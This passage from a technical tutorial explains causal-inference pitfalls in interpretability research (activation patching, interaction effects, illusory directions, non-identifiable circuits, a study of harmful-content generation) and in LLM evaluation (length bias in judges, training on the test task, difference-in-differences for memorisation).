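$$\text{INT} = (0.9 - 0.5) - (0.2 - 0.1) = 0.3$$

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers often take for an indirect effect consists of a "pure" indirect effect and an interaction of this kind. The pure indirect effect is the denoising result, 0.1. The pure direct effect is what the change of prompt does while the part keeps its harmless activation, which is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. With the interaction, these add up to the total effect:

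$$0.8 = \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{pure indirect}} + \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{pure direct}} + \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{interaction}}$$

A sum of two terms also works if it counts the interaction exactly once. The researcher can add the noising result to the pure direct effect ($0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$), or add the denoising result to the direct effect with the part in its harmful state, which is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ ($0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$). Adding the denoising result to the pure direct effect ($0.1 + 0.4$) leaves the interaction out, and adding the noising result to the other direct effect ($0.4 + 0.7$) counts it twice.

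A total effect described as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect is easy to misread. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes it this way and takes a weak indirect effect to mean that the mediator doesn't play a strong causal role. In the refusal example, a researcher who ran only the denoising experiment would find an indirect effect of 0.1 and attribute the other 0.7 to the rest of the model, even though 0.3 of that 0.7 disappears if the part being measured stays in its harmless state.

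The interaction can even account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two treat a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works.

Which result to report depends on the question. The noising result measures how many refusals a developer would lose if the part stopped responding to harmful prompts, while the denoising result shows whether the part's response to a harmful prompt is enough to make the model refuse a harmless one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a part is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. In this example the part is neither in the strict sense, because the model still refuses half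 the time without the part's contribution, and that contribution alone seldom makes it refuse.

The same effect name can refer to either direction, noising or denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising result, but Pearl (2001) used it for the quantity that denoising measures. To identify the direction, a reader has to check which prompt the model was reading when the researcher inserted the activation.

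Some interactions result only from the scale of measurement. Suppose a model refuses a harmless prompt with probability 0.5 and a harmful one with probability 0.99, and the part's response to the harmful prompt always adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal. Noising would then lower the probability by 0.06 and denoising would raise it by 0.38, although both change the log-odds by 2. The original example is different because its effects are unequal even in log-odds, at 2.20 and 0.81.

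### Interactions in real models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in several models. For a task in which the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of heads in GPT-2 small from noising and denoising were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the task with John and Mary, they used a second prompt with three unrelated names, and the correlation was 0.51. In the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so a researcher's list of important heads would depend mostly on whether she chose noising or denoising.

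They also proved a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \kappa$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the part's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the part, and $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the range in question. The interaction is therefore small if the prompts are nearly alike, and zero if the later computation simply adds the two changes. This explains a result of Vig and colleagues, who found that the two directions agreed closely on one of their datasets and assumed that there was no interaction. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, their prompts differed by a single pronoun.

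In GPT-2 small, the head with the largest denoising effect in the John and Mary task raised the logit difference by 2.58. Noising the same head lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth by noising effect. Its interaction was −2.28. A negative interaction means that the head matters less when the rest of the model runs on the original prompt, for instance because other heads can supply the same information.

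Nine other heads, which help the model detect that a name occurs twice, showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads under noising, but only one did under denoising. Their signal is of little use unless later heads have also received the original prompt.

Choosing nearly identical prompts would bring the two rankings closer together, but it can hide parts of the model that matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in the sentence, the rankings agreed well (a correlation of 0.92). But each prompt still repeated a name, so four of the heads that help detect the repetition dropped out of the top 26.

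The effects of separate parts don't add up either, so summing the effects of single heads doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing a group of them. Patching the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the 26 are intact but push it towards the wrong name when the 26 are patched.

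Researchers often test methods for locating a model's mechanisms on small transformers compiled from ordinary programs, whose mechanisms they already know. Of 129 such programs, 99 had practically no interaction for any part or pair of inputs. Success on these programs is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in trained models.

### A study of harmful answers

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied mediation analysis to six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from a modified version of AdvBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. Another language model had produced a harmless partner for each request by replacing a few keywords. Ganguli and Moraffah ran the harmful request, inserted activations from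 the harmless one, and calculated

$$\text{IE}(M) = |P_{\text{hf}} - P_{\text{hl}}| - |P^*_{\text{hf}}(M) - P_{\text{hl}}|$$

Here $P_{\text{hf}}$ and $P_{\text{hl}}$ are the model's next-token probabilities after the harmful and the harmless request, and $P^*_{\text{hf}}(M)$ are those after the harmful request with part $M$ patched. The bars denote the sum of absolute differences over all tokens, which ranges from 0 to 2. A positive value means the patch moved the model's prediction towards the one it makes for the harmless request.

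Ganguli and Moraffah found that the effect was near zero when they patched middle layers, positive for late layers and negative for the last one. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, patching an MLP had an effect of up to about 0.15, while patching most attention blocks had almost none. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of the late MLPs was only about 0.01. They conclude that harmful content arises mainly from failures in the late MLPs, and that a few neurons in the last layer act as a gate that lets it through.

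However, switching between the paired requests is a compound treatment, because it changes the topic as well as the harmfulness. One pair asks for a tutorial on how to make "an bomb" or "a book", and another asks how to teach children to use firearms or computers. In the first pair, the switch also removes a grammatical mistake. Any part that helps the model write about books rather than bombs could have a positive effect, even if it has no role in refusal. Late layers may well affect the choice of words on any topic, because they are close to the output. To check this, a researcher could patch between two harmless requests, such as one for a book and one for a cake. If the late MLPs had similar effects there, the original result would have little to do with harm.

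The outcome is also a poor match for the question, because the formula measures the distance between predictions for one token, and a shift towards the harmless prediction could have many causes. In a closer analysis of the bomb and book pair, the largest effect was 0.26, at layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the patch changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter". Ganguli and Moraffah interpret such changes as bypassing safety guardrails, but neither token looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

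A well-trained model will also refuse many of these requests. If it refuses the bomb tutorial but writes the book tutorial, a part that distinguishes the two runs may be helping to produce the refusal rather than harmful content.

The negative effect of the last layer is hard to reconcile with the procedure. Ganguli and Moraffah say they replaced all hidden states at a layer. If this covered the whole residual stream for every token, the model would continue exactly as in the harmless run, and the effect would take its largest possible value at every layer. But the effect was near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last, so either the replacement covered less than that or the tokens of the two requests didn't line up. Either problem could push the prediction away from the harmless one, even if the last layer contains no gate.

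The evidence for a small set of responsible neurons is also weak. Patching small blocks of neurons had average effects of about 0.0001, with no statistically significant peak in most models. Ganguli and Moraffah infer from this that a very sparse set of neurons is responsible, but many neurons that each contribute a little would give the same averages. If a sparse set were responsible, a few blocks should have large effects.

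They also used their results to defend the models against harmful requests. Steering the three late layers with the largest effects towards "harmless" improved the models' defence by about 4%. The improvement would support their account of where harmful content arises only if the same steering worked less well at other layers.

The study patched in only one direction, so its indirect effects include any interaction with the rest of the model. Running the reverse experiment, with harmful activations in the harmless run, would show how large that interaction is. To find out what makes a model produce harmful content, a researcher would also need pairs of runs in which the model refuses a harmful request in one and answers the same request in the other. For example, she could compare a request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak, patch between the two, and measure how often the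 model refuses. Because the jailbreak adds words, she would again need a baseline, such as the same request inside a harmless passage as long as the jailbreak.

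## Testing whether an internal explanation is the only one that fits

Suppose either of two attention heads can make a model refuse a harmful request on its own. A researcher removes head A, and the model still refuses. She restores A and removes head B, and the model refuses again. She might conclude that neither head matters, although removing both would stop the refusals.

At least three explanations fit what she has seen, and she needs further experiments to choose between them:

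| Explanation | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A removed, B held at its usual activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head matters | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Either head is enough | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| B takes over only if A is gone | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Complies |

Removing both attention heads, A and B, shows whether they matter at all. To find out whether B is only a backup for A, a researcher has to remove A and hold B at the activation recorded in the intact run. A backup is inactive in that run, so holding B at that activation stops it from taking over.

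Backups exist in real models. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), found that usually inactive parts of a language model can become active when a researcher removes an earlier part. The earlier part then looks unimportant even if the model normally relies on it. Testing for backups is laborious because the researcher rarely knows which parts to remove together, and there are many combinations to try. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

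Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if a researcher can't tell them apart with the experiments available to her. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence determines the class but not which hypothesis in it is true. If the researcher can only remove one head at a time, all three explanations in the table belong to one class. Removing both heads splits the class, and holding B fixed splits it again. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

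### A patch that opens an unused route

Researchers often patch something smaller than a head, such as a single direction in the activations. If $a$ is the activation in the current run, $a'$ is the activation in the other run, and $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v$$

If changing only the activation along $v$ changes the output as expected, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model uses $v$ to carry the information that differs between the runs.

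Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this conclusion is wrong. It has one input $x$ and three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

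Let the current input be 1 and the other input 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5. Patching along $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which combines the first two units, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected unit's value differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of this difference to the dormant unit. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the first two units carry the input. However, no input produces $(3, 2, 1)$, so the patch has pushed the network outside its normal range.

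The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They found a direction to patch using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction step by step until patching it changes the output as intended. In the table, a fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that, on average, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

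| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing everything in the MLP slightly helped the model to give the right name, yet replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues found that this patch made the MLP's output differ strongly between the two name orders, in the opposite way to normal. They conclude that the patch activated a dormant route. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect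 without its disconnected part, so it passed the same test.

They expect such directions to be common in MLPs. This one has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from the output.

### The reply to the illusion argument

Several developers of DAS responded in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard Makelov et al.'s findings as facts about how networks arrange information and reject the word "illusion".

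They argue that the test can reject a correct explanation. They applied it to the third unit of the tiny network, which both sides accept as the real carrier. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder alone moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the direction look even more illusory. The misleading combination of the first two units also passes, because its rescaled remainder is the same. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes real carriers from illusory ones. The contrast between the MLP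 and the residual stream in GPT-2 small is better evidence that the test can tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by the logit difference. It fell by 46.7%, but only 4.2% of answers changed, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about 50% without changing any answer. But GPT-2 small started far from even odds, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Nearly halving the logit difference would reduce those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several parts of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size would together change the answer.

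Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues also looked for illusory directions in factual recall, and trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer for that pair, and would probably fail on any other. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

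Much of the dispute is about what a successful patch is supposed to show. The experiment supports the claim that a developer can influence the answer through the MLP direction, but the result for the whole MLP is strong evidence that GPT-2 small doesn't normally use this direction to carry the order of the names.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Dormant routes may also explain why editing a fact can work in weights that supposedly don't store it. Some researchers have used a form of activation patching to locate a fact in a model's weights and then changed those weights. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits can also work in other weights.

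Let $W$ be the matrix that turns an MLP's internal activations $a$ into its output. Adding $c$ units of a direction $v$ to the activations gives the output

$$W(a + cv) = Wa + c\,Wv$$

An editor can get the same output on this prompt without touching the activations, by choosing a vector $u$ with $u \cdot a = c$ and replacing $W$ with

$$W' = W + (Wv)\,u^\top$$

Any direction that changes the answer when patched has a matching rank-one edit to the model's weights, even if the direction works through a dormant route. If a researcher makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing layer 10, she has shown that layer 10 can control the answer, but the model may have stored the original fact elsewhere.

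A successful edit is evidence of where a model stores a fact only if equally strong edits in other layers work less well. The test should also include related questions, because Makelov and colleagues note that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it.

### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers can't test every possible explanation of a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

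They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network's neurons and connections, that still computed XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A neuron may match more than one gate, depending on which activations are counted as 0 and which as 1. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1, it computes OR with a cut-off of 0.3 and AND with a cut-off of 0.7. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

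Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in which parts of the network carry it out. By this definition, most of the explanations they found were incompatible.

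The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

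These counts probably overstate how many genuinely different explanations there are, since a complete list of circuits would include copies that differ by one harmless connection. The networks were also far simpler than language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, adding gates reduced the number of explanations until there were four gates. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so it might have fewer alternative explanations. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears at that scale, so a researcher who finds one working circuit can't assume it is the only one.

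### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables under which intervening on a variable has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

For a sentence about two people, such as John and Mary, the proposed algorithm might first determine the order of the names and then use it to choose the answer. To test this, a researcher replaces the part of the network's state that supposedly encodes the order with the same part from a run on another sentence, then checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same replacement. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the answers match.

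A network may encode a variable in something other than a particular set of neurons, so researchers usually apply an invertible map $\varphi$ to the activations, replace some of the resulting coordinates, and apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. DAS uses a linear map, so replacing one coordinate amounts to patching along a direction. The definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

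Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible map, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer preserves all information about the input;
- some activation at every layer would produce each possible output;
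- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a distinct activation. An unrestricted map can therefore act like a lookup table, assigning each combination of inputs an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer, in which case the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network.

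Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models, a family of small open language models, using sentences with two names. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. The largest model they tested began to perform the task well only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

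In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, the complexity of the map affected where the variables seemed to be. Accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps, as if the variables were no longer accessible there, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps.

This qualifies Wu and colleagues' claim that an accuracy of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. The claim is informative only if the map can't solve the task on its own. Restricting the map to linear functions helps but isn't a complete safeguard, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and the misleading direction in GPT-2 small was also linear.

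Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly. In other cases, they know of no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. One of their experiments suggests a useful check, which is to test the map on sentences containing names that were absent from the training sentences. The non-linear map had low accuracy on these sentences, whereas a map that had found a general rule about name order should have worked for new names.

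### Whether uniqueness matters

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers making a claim about a model's internals should state the estimand, the kinds of intervention they consider, and the equivalence class that their evidence leaves open. In their example, researchers patch some parts of a model, see a change in behaviour, and report having found "the mechanism". Other parts might produce the behaviour just as well, so before making that claim the researchers would have to say what counts as a mechanism and rule out the alternatives.

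A pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that researchers choose measurable tasks where success would indicate progress towards their real goal. Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously, pointing out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions.

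Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail later. As examples of such failures, they cite edits that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased and steering that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. They think researchers who know which assumptions a result depends on can check those assumptions before deployment.

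The answer is persuasive for safety, but it doesn't require a single true explanation. A developer who wants to prune the XOR network and keep its output can use any of the 85 circuits. The choice matters if two explanations predict different results for something she plans to do. In the example with two heads, a developer who believes that only head A produces refusals may think monitoring A is enough. If B can produce refusals too, A's activity may reveal little about what the model will do. She therefore needs an experiment that separates these two explanations, but she doesn't need to separate every possible pair.

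Formal guarantees of identifiability depend on assumptions about how concepts vary in the data, and these may be hard to verify for a large language model. Joshi and colleagues say that their framework can indicate which changes in the data are likely to cause failure, but they leave testing such predictions in advance to future work.

### An audit of stated assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) examined whether interpretability researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu judged that eight of the papers at least partly used a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism was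 the cause.

The ten papers were a deliberate selection coded by one person, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether the main text has such a section, so the second result adds little to the first.

The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it relied on a validation score instead. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers relied on a validation score instead, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

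Their descriptions of individual papers also need checking. They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, but those researchers set out to show that this assumption can fail. They also say Huang and colleagues assumed that single neurons are appropriate causal units, but Wu and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, describe it as an assessment of another group's proposal for explaining neurons.

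The proposal Lin and Liu draw from the audit doesn't depend on its counts. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that the numbered section could become a formality, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

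### Assumptions and tests

Researchers can use the following list before claiming that a part, direction or circuit explains a behaviour. Not every item applies to every study, and passing a test makes an assumption more credible but doesn't prove it.

| Assumption | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No other part can do the same job | Remove likely substitutes together; then remove one part and hold later parts at their recorded activations | The behaviour disappears only when several parts are gone or later parts can't adjust |
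| The model normally uses the patched direction | Patch the whole component, then patch the direction without its disconnected part | The whole component has no effect, or most of the direction's effect vanishes |
| The patched activations are within the normal range | Compare them with activations from many ordinary prompts | Ordinary prompts never produce similar values |
| The measure reflects the behaviour | Report both the change in log-odds and the share of answers that change | One moves a lot and the other hardly moves |
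| The search found structure in the trained model | Run the same search on a copy with random weights | The random copy scores about as well |
| The map hasn't memorised its training examples | Test it on new names, facts and wordings | Accuracy falls sharply |
| The conclusion doesn't depend on the chosen map | Repeat the analysis with simpler and more complex maps | The variable seems to move to another layer |
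| A successful edit shows where the model stores a fact | Make equally strong edits elsewhere | They work equally well |
| No rival explanation fits equally well | Build at least one rival and find an intervention for which the two predict different outputs | The rival predicts the result as well or better |

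## Estimating causes from data nobody randomised

A researcher can change a prompt or an activation as often as she likes, but she cannot control most of the decisions that shape a model. A developer trains a large model once, on one body of text, because retraining costs too much. Rival models differ in size, data, training method and date all at once. Users decide what to ask, and a router selects which model answers.

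*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* argues that developers often have to answer causal questions from logs anyway. Besides confounding like that in the router's log, it warns that only some answers are rated, and that the ratings often come from a possibly biased judge rather than from the person who asked. Statisticians and economists have study designs for such data. Each design replaces randomisation with an assumption, and its result is only as credible as that assumption.

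### Adjusting for the length of an answer

Adjustment compares units that are alike in some measured variable, such as the router's two models on equally difficult queries. Evaluators have adjusted for answer length when ranking chatbots, because both people and automated judges tend to prefer long answers.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a chatbot answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether each answer is better than one from a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that this score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

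They then fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With a fixed baseline, it has the form

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi_m\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the general advantage of model $m$ over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both models wrote answers of the same length. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts.

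The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered only 38 models and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the gain may be partly luck. Arena voters also like long answers, so agreement with them can't show that the correction removed the right amount of length bias.

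The Arena's operators soon applied the same idea to the votes themselves. Their ranking used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and sets the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ to $\text{logistic}(\beta_i - \beta_j)$. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \text{logistic}(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma \cdot z)$$

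Here $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. Length mattered most. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone.

### Adjusting for something the treatment changed

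A query's difficulty exists before a router chooses a model, but an answer's length depends on the model that wrote it. Length is therefore a mediator between the model and the vote, as faculty was between sex and admission, so holding it fixed discards part of the model's effect. The corrected rankings estimate a controlled direct effect, the difference that the choice of model would make if all answers had the same length. The usefulness of that estimate to an evaluator depends on why the long answers win.

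Suppose that model A shows its working in 80% of its answers and model B in 20%, and that answers with working are long while the others are short (the numbers are invented). When only one answer shows its working, voters choose it 80% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. A then wins

$$0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.04 \times 0.2 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 68\%$$

of the votes, where 0.64 is the share of pairs in which only A shows its working and 0.04 is the share in which only B does. Among pairs of equal length, A wins 50%. A ranking that controls for length would call the models equal, although voters prefer A for a good reason.

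If the long answers instead contain padding rather than working, and voters are swayed by it at the same rate, the lengths and votes are identical, but 50% is the better measure of A's merit. Regressing votes on length cannot distinguish the two situations.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better, and they planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Choosing at random which models a voter sees would not be enough, because the length of the answers would still depend on the models. The remaining gap in the AlpacaEval results, between 41.9% and 51.6%, is similarly ambiguous. It could be leftover length bias, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

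The regression also relies on positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that each model has to produce both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it does. If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers.

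A developer could exploit the correction by cutting answers short whenever the model does badly. The bad answers would then all be short, and the regression would attribute their poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues discourage this by penalising large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes a poor result to the model first.

Newer methods don't require the evaluator to name the judge's biases in advance. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* describes ways to combine many automated ratings with a small sample of human ones. In the simplest version, the evaluator takes the judge's average rating and adds the average gap between human and judge on the answers that both rated:

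$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the judge's rating and $h$ is the human's. If the judge prefers a model in 70% of 10,000 comparisons, but in a random sample of 500 it prefers the model in 71% and people do so in 61%, the estimate is $70 - 10 = 60\%$. The 500 comparisons have to be a random sample of the 10,000. If the human raters skipped the longest or hardest answers, the gap they reveal may not apply to the rest.

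### Giving every model the same preparation

Outside researchers can't adjust for a variable that only the developer can measure. Developers rarely publish their training data, so these researchers can't tell how much training a model has had for a particular kind of test. For instance, a developer can add multiple-choice questions to the training text without using any from the test itself.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They examined 56 base models, which are models before any training as assistants, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted

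$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $c$ is the point at which accuracy begins to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models from after November 2023. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention practices that may amount to training on the test task. The coefficient $\theta$ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

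They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, and both leads disappeared. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. On MMLU, the estimated lead stayed within half a point of zero even when they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for the newer models only. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

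The design assumes that after enough practice, a model's earlier practice no longer matters. If it still matters, newer models keep some of their head start. The design also assumes that practice after the main training has much the same effect as practice during it.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Fine-tuning only a copy of each older model gave the copies a similar lead over the originals, and fine-tuning both groups removed it. In the other experiment, newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format, where a model scores each possible answer as a continuation of the question. They gained a large lead when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Switching MMLU to the continuation format removed their lead there. Since the questions stayed the same, newer models seem to have been better at the multiple-choice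 format rather than more knowledgeable.

This training is a mediator in the paper's causal diagram, despite the word "confounds" in the title, because a model's date influences how much of the training it gets, which influences its accuracy. Giving every model the same fine-tuning therefore estimates the part of the date's effect that doesn't pass through this training. That estimate is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune whichever base model it picks. The original scores are more relevant to a company that will use the model as it is, because that company also benefits from the earlier training.

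### Comparing changes over time

Suppose a developer trained a model on data that included private emails, and she wants to know how much the model memorised them. The model may give an email a high probability just because the email is easy to predict, so she needs to know what probability the model would have given it without training on it. Training new models without the email would be expensive, and the results would describe models of that type rather than the one she has.

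Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, solved this problem for batches of text with a design called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the log-probability of a batch changed after the model trained on it, and subtracted the change for texts that the model never trained on. Here is an example with invented average log-probabilities:

| | Just before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Change |
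|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −520 | −480 | +40 |
| Texts held out of training | −530 | −510 | +20 |

The estimated effect of training on the batch is

$$\hat{\tau} = [-480 - (-520)] - [-510 - (-530)] = 40 - 20 = 20$$

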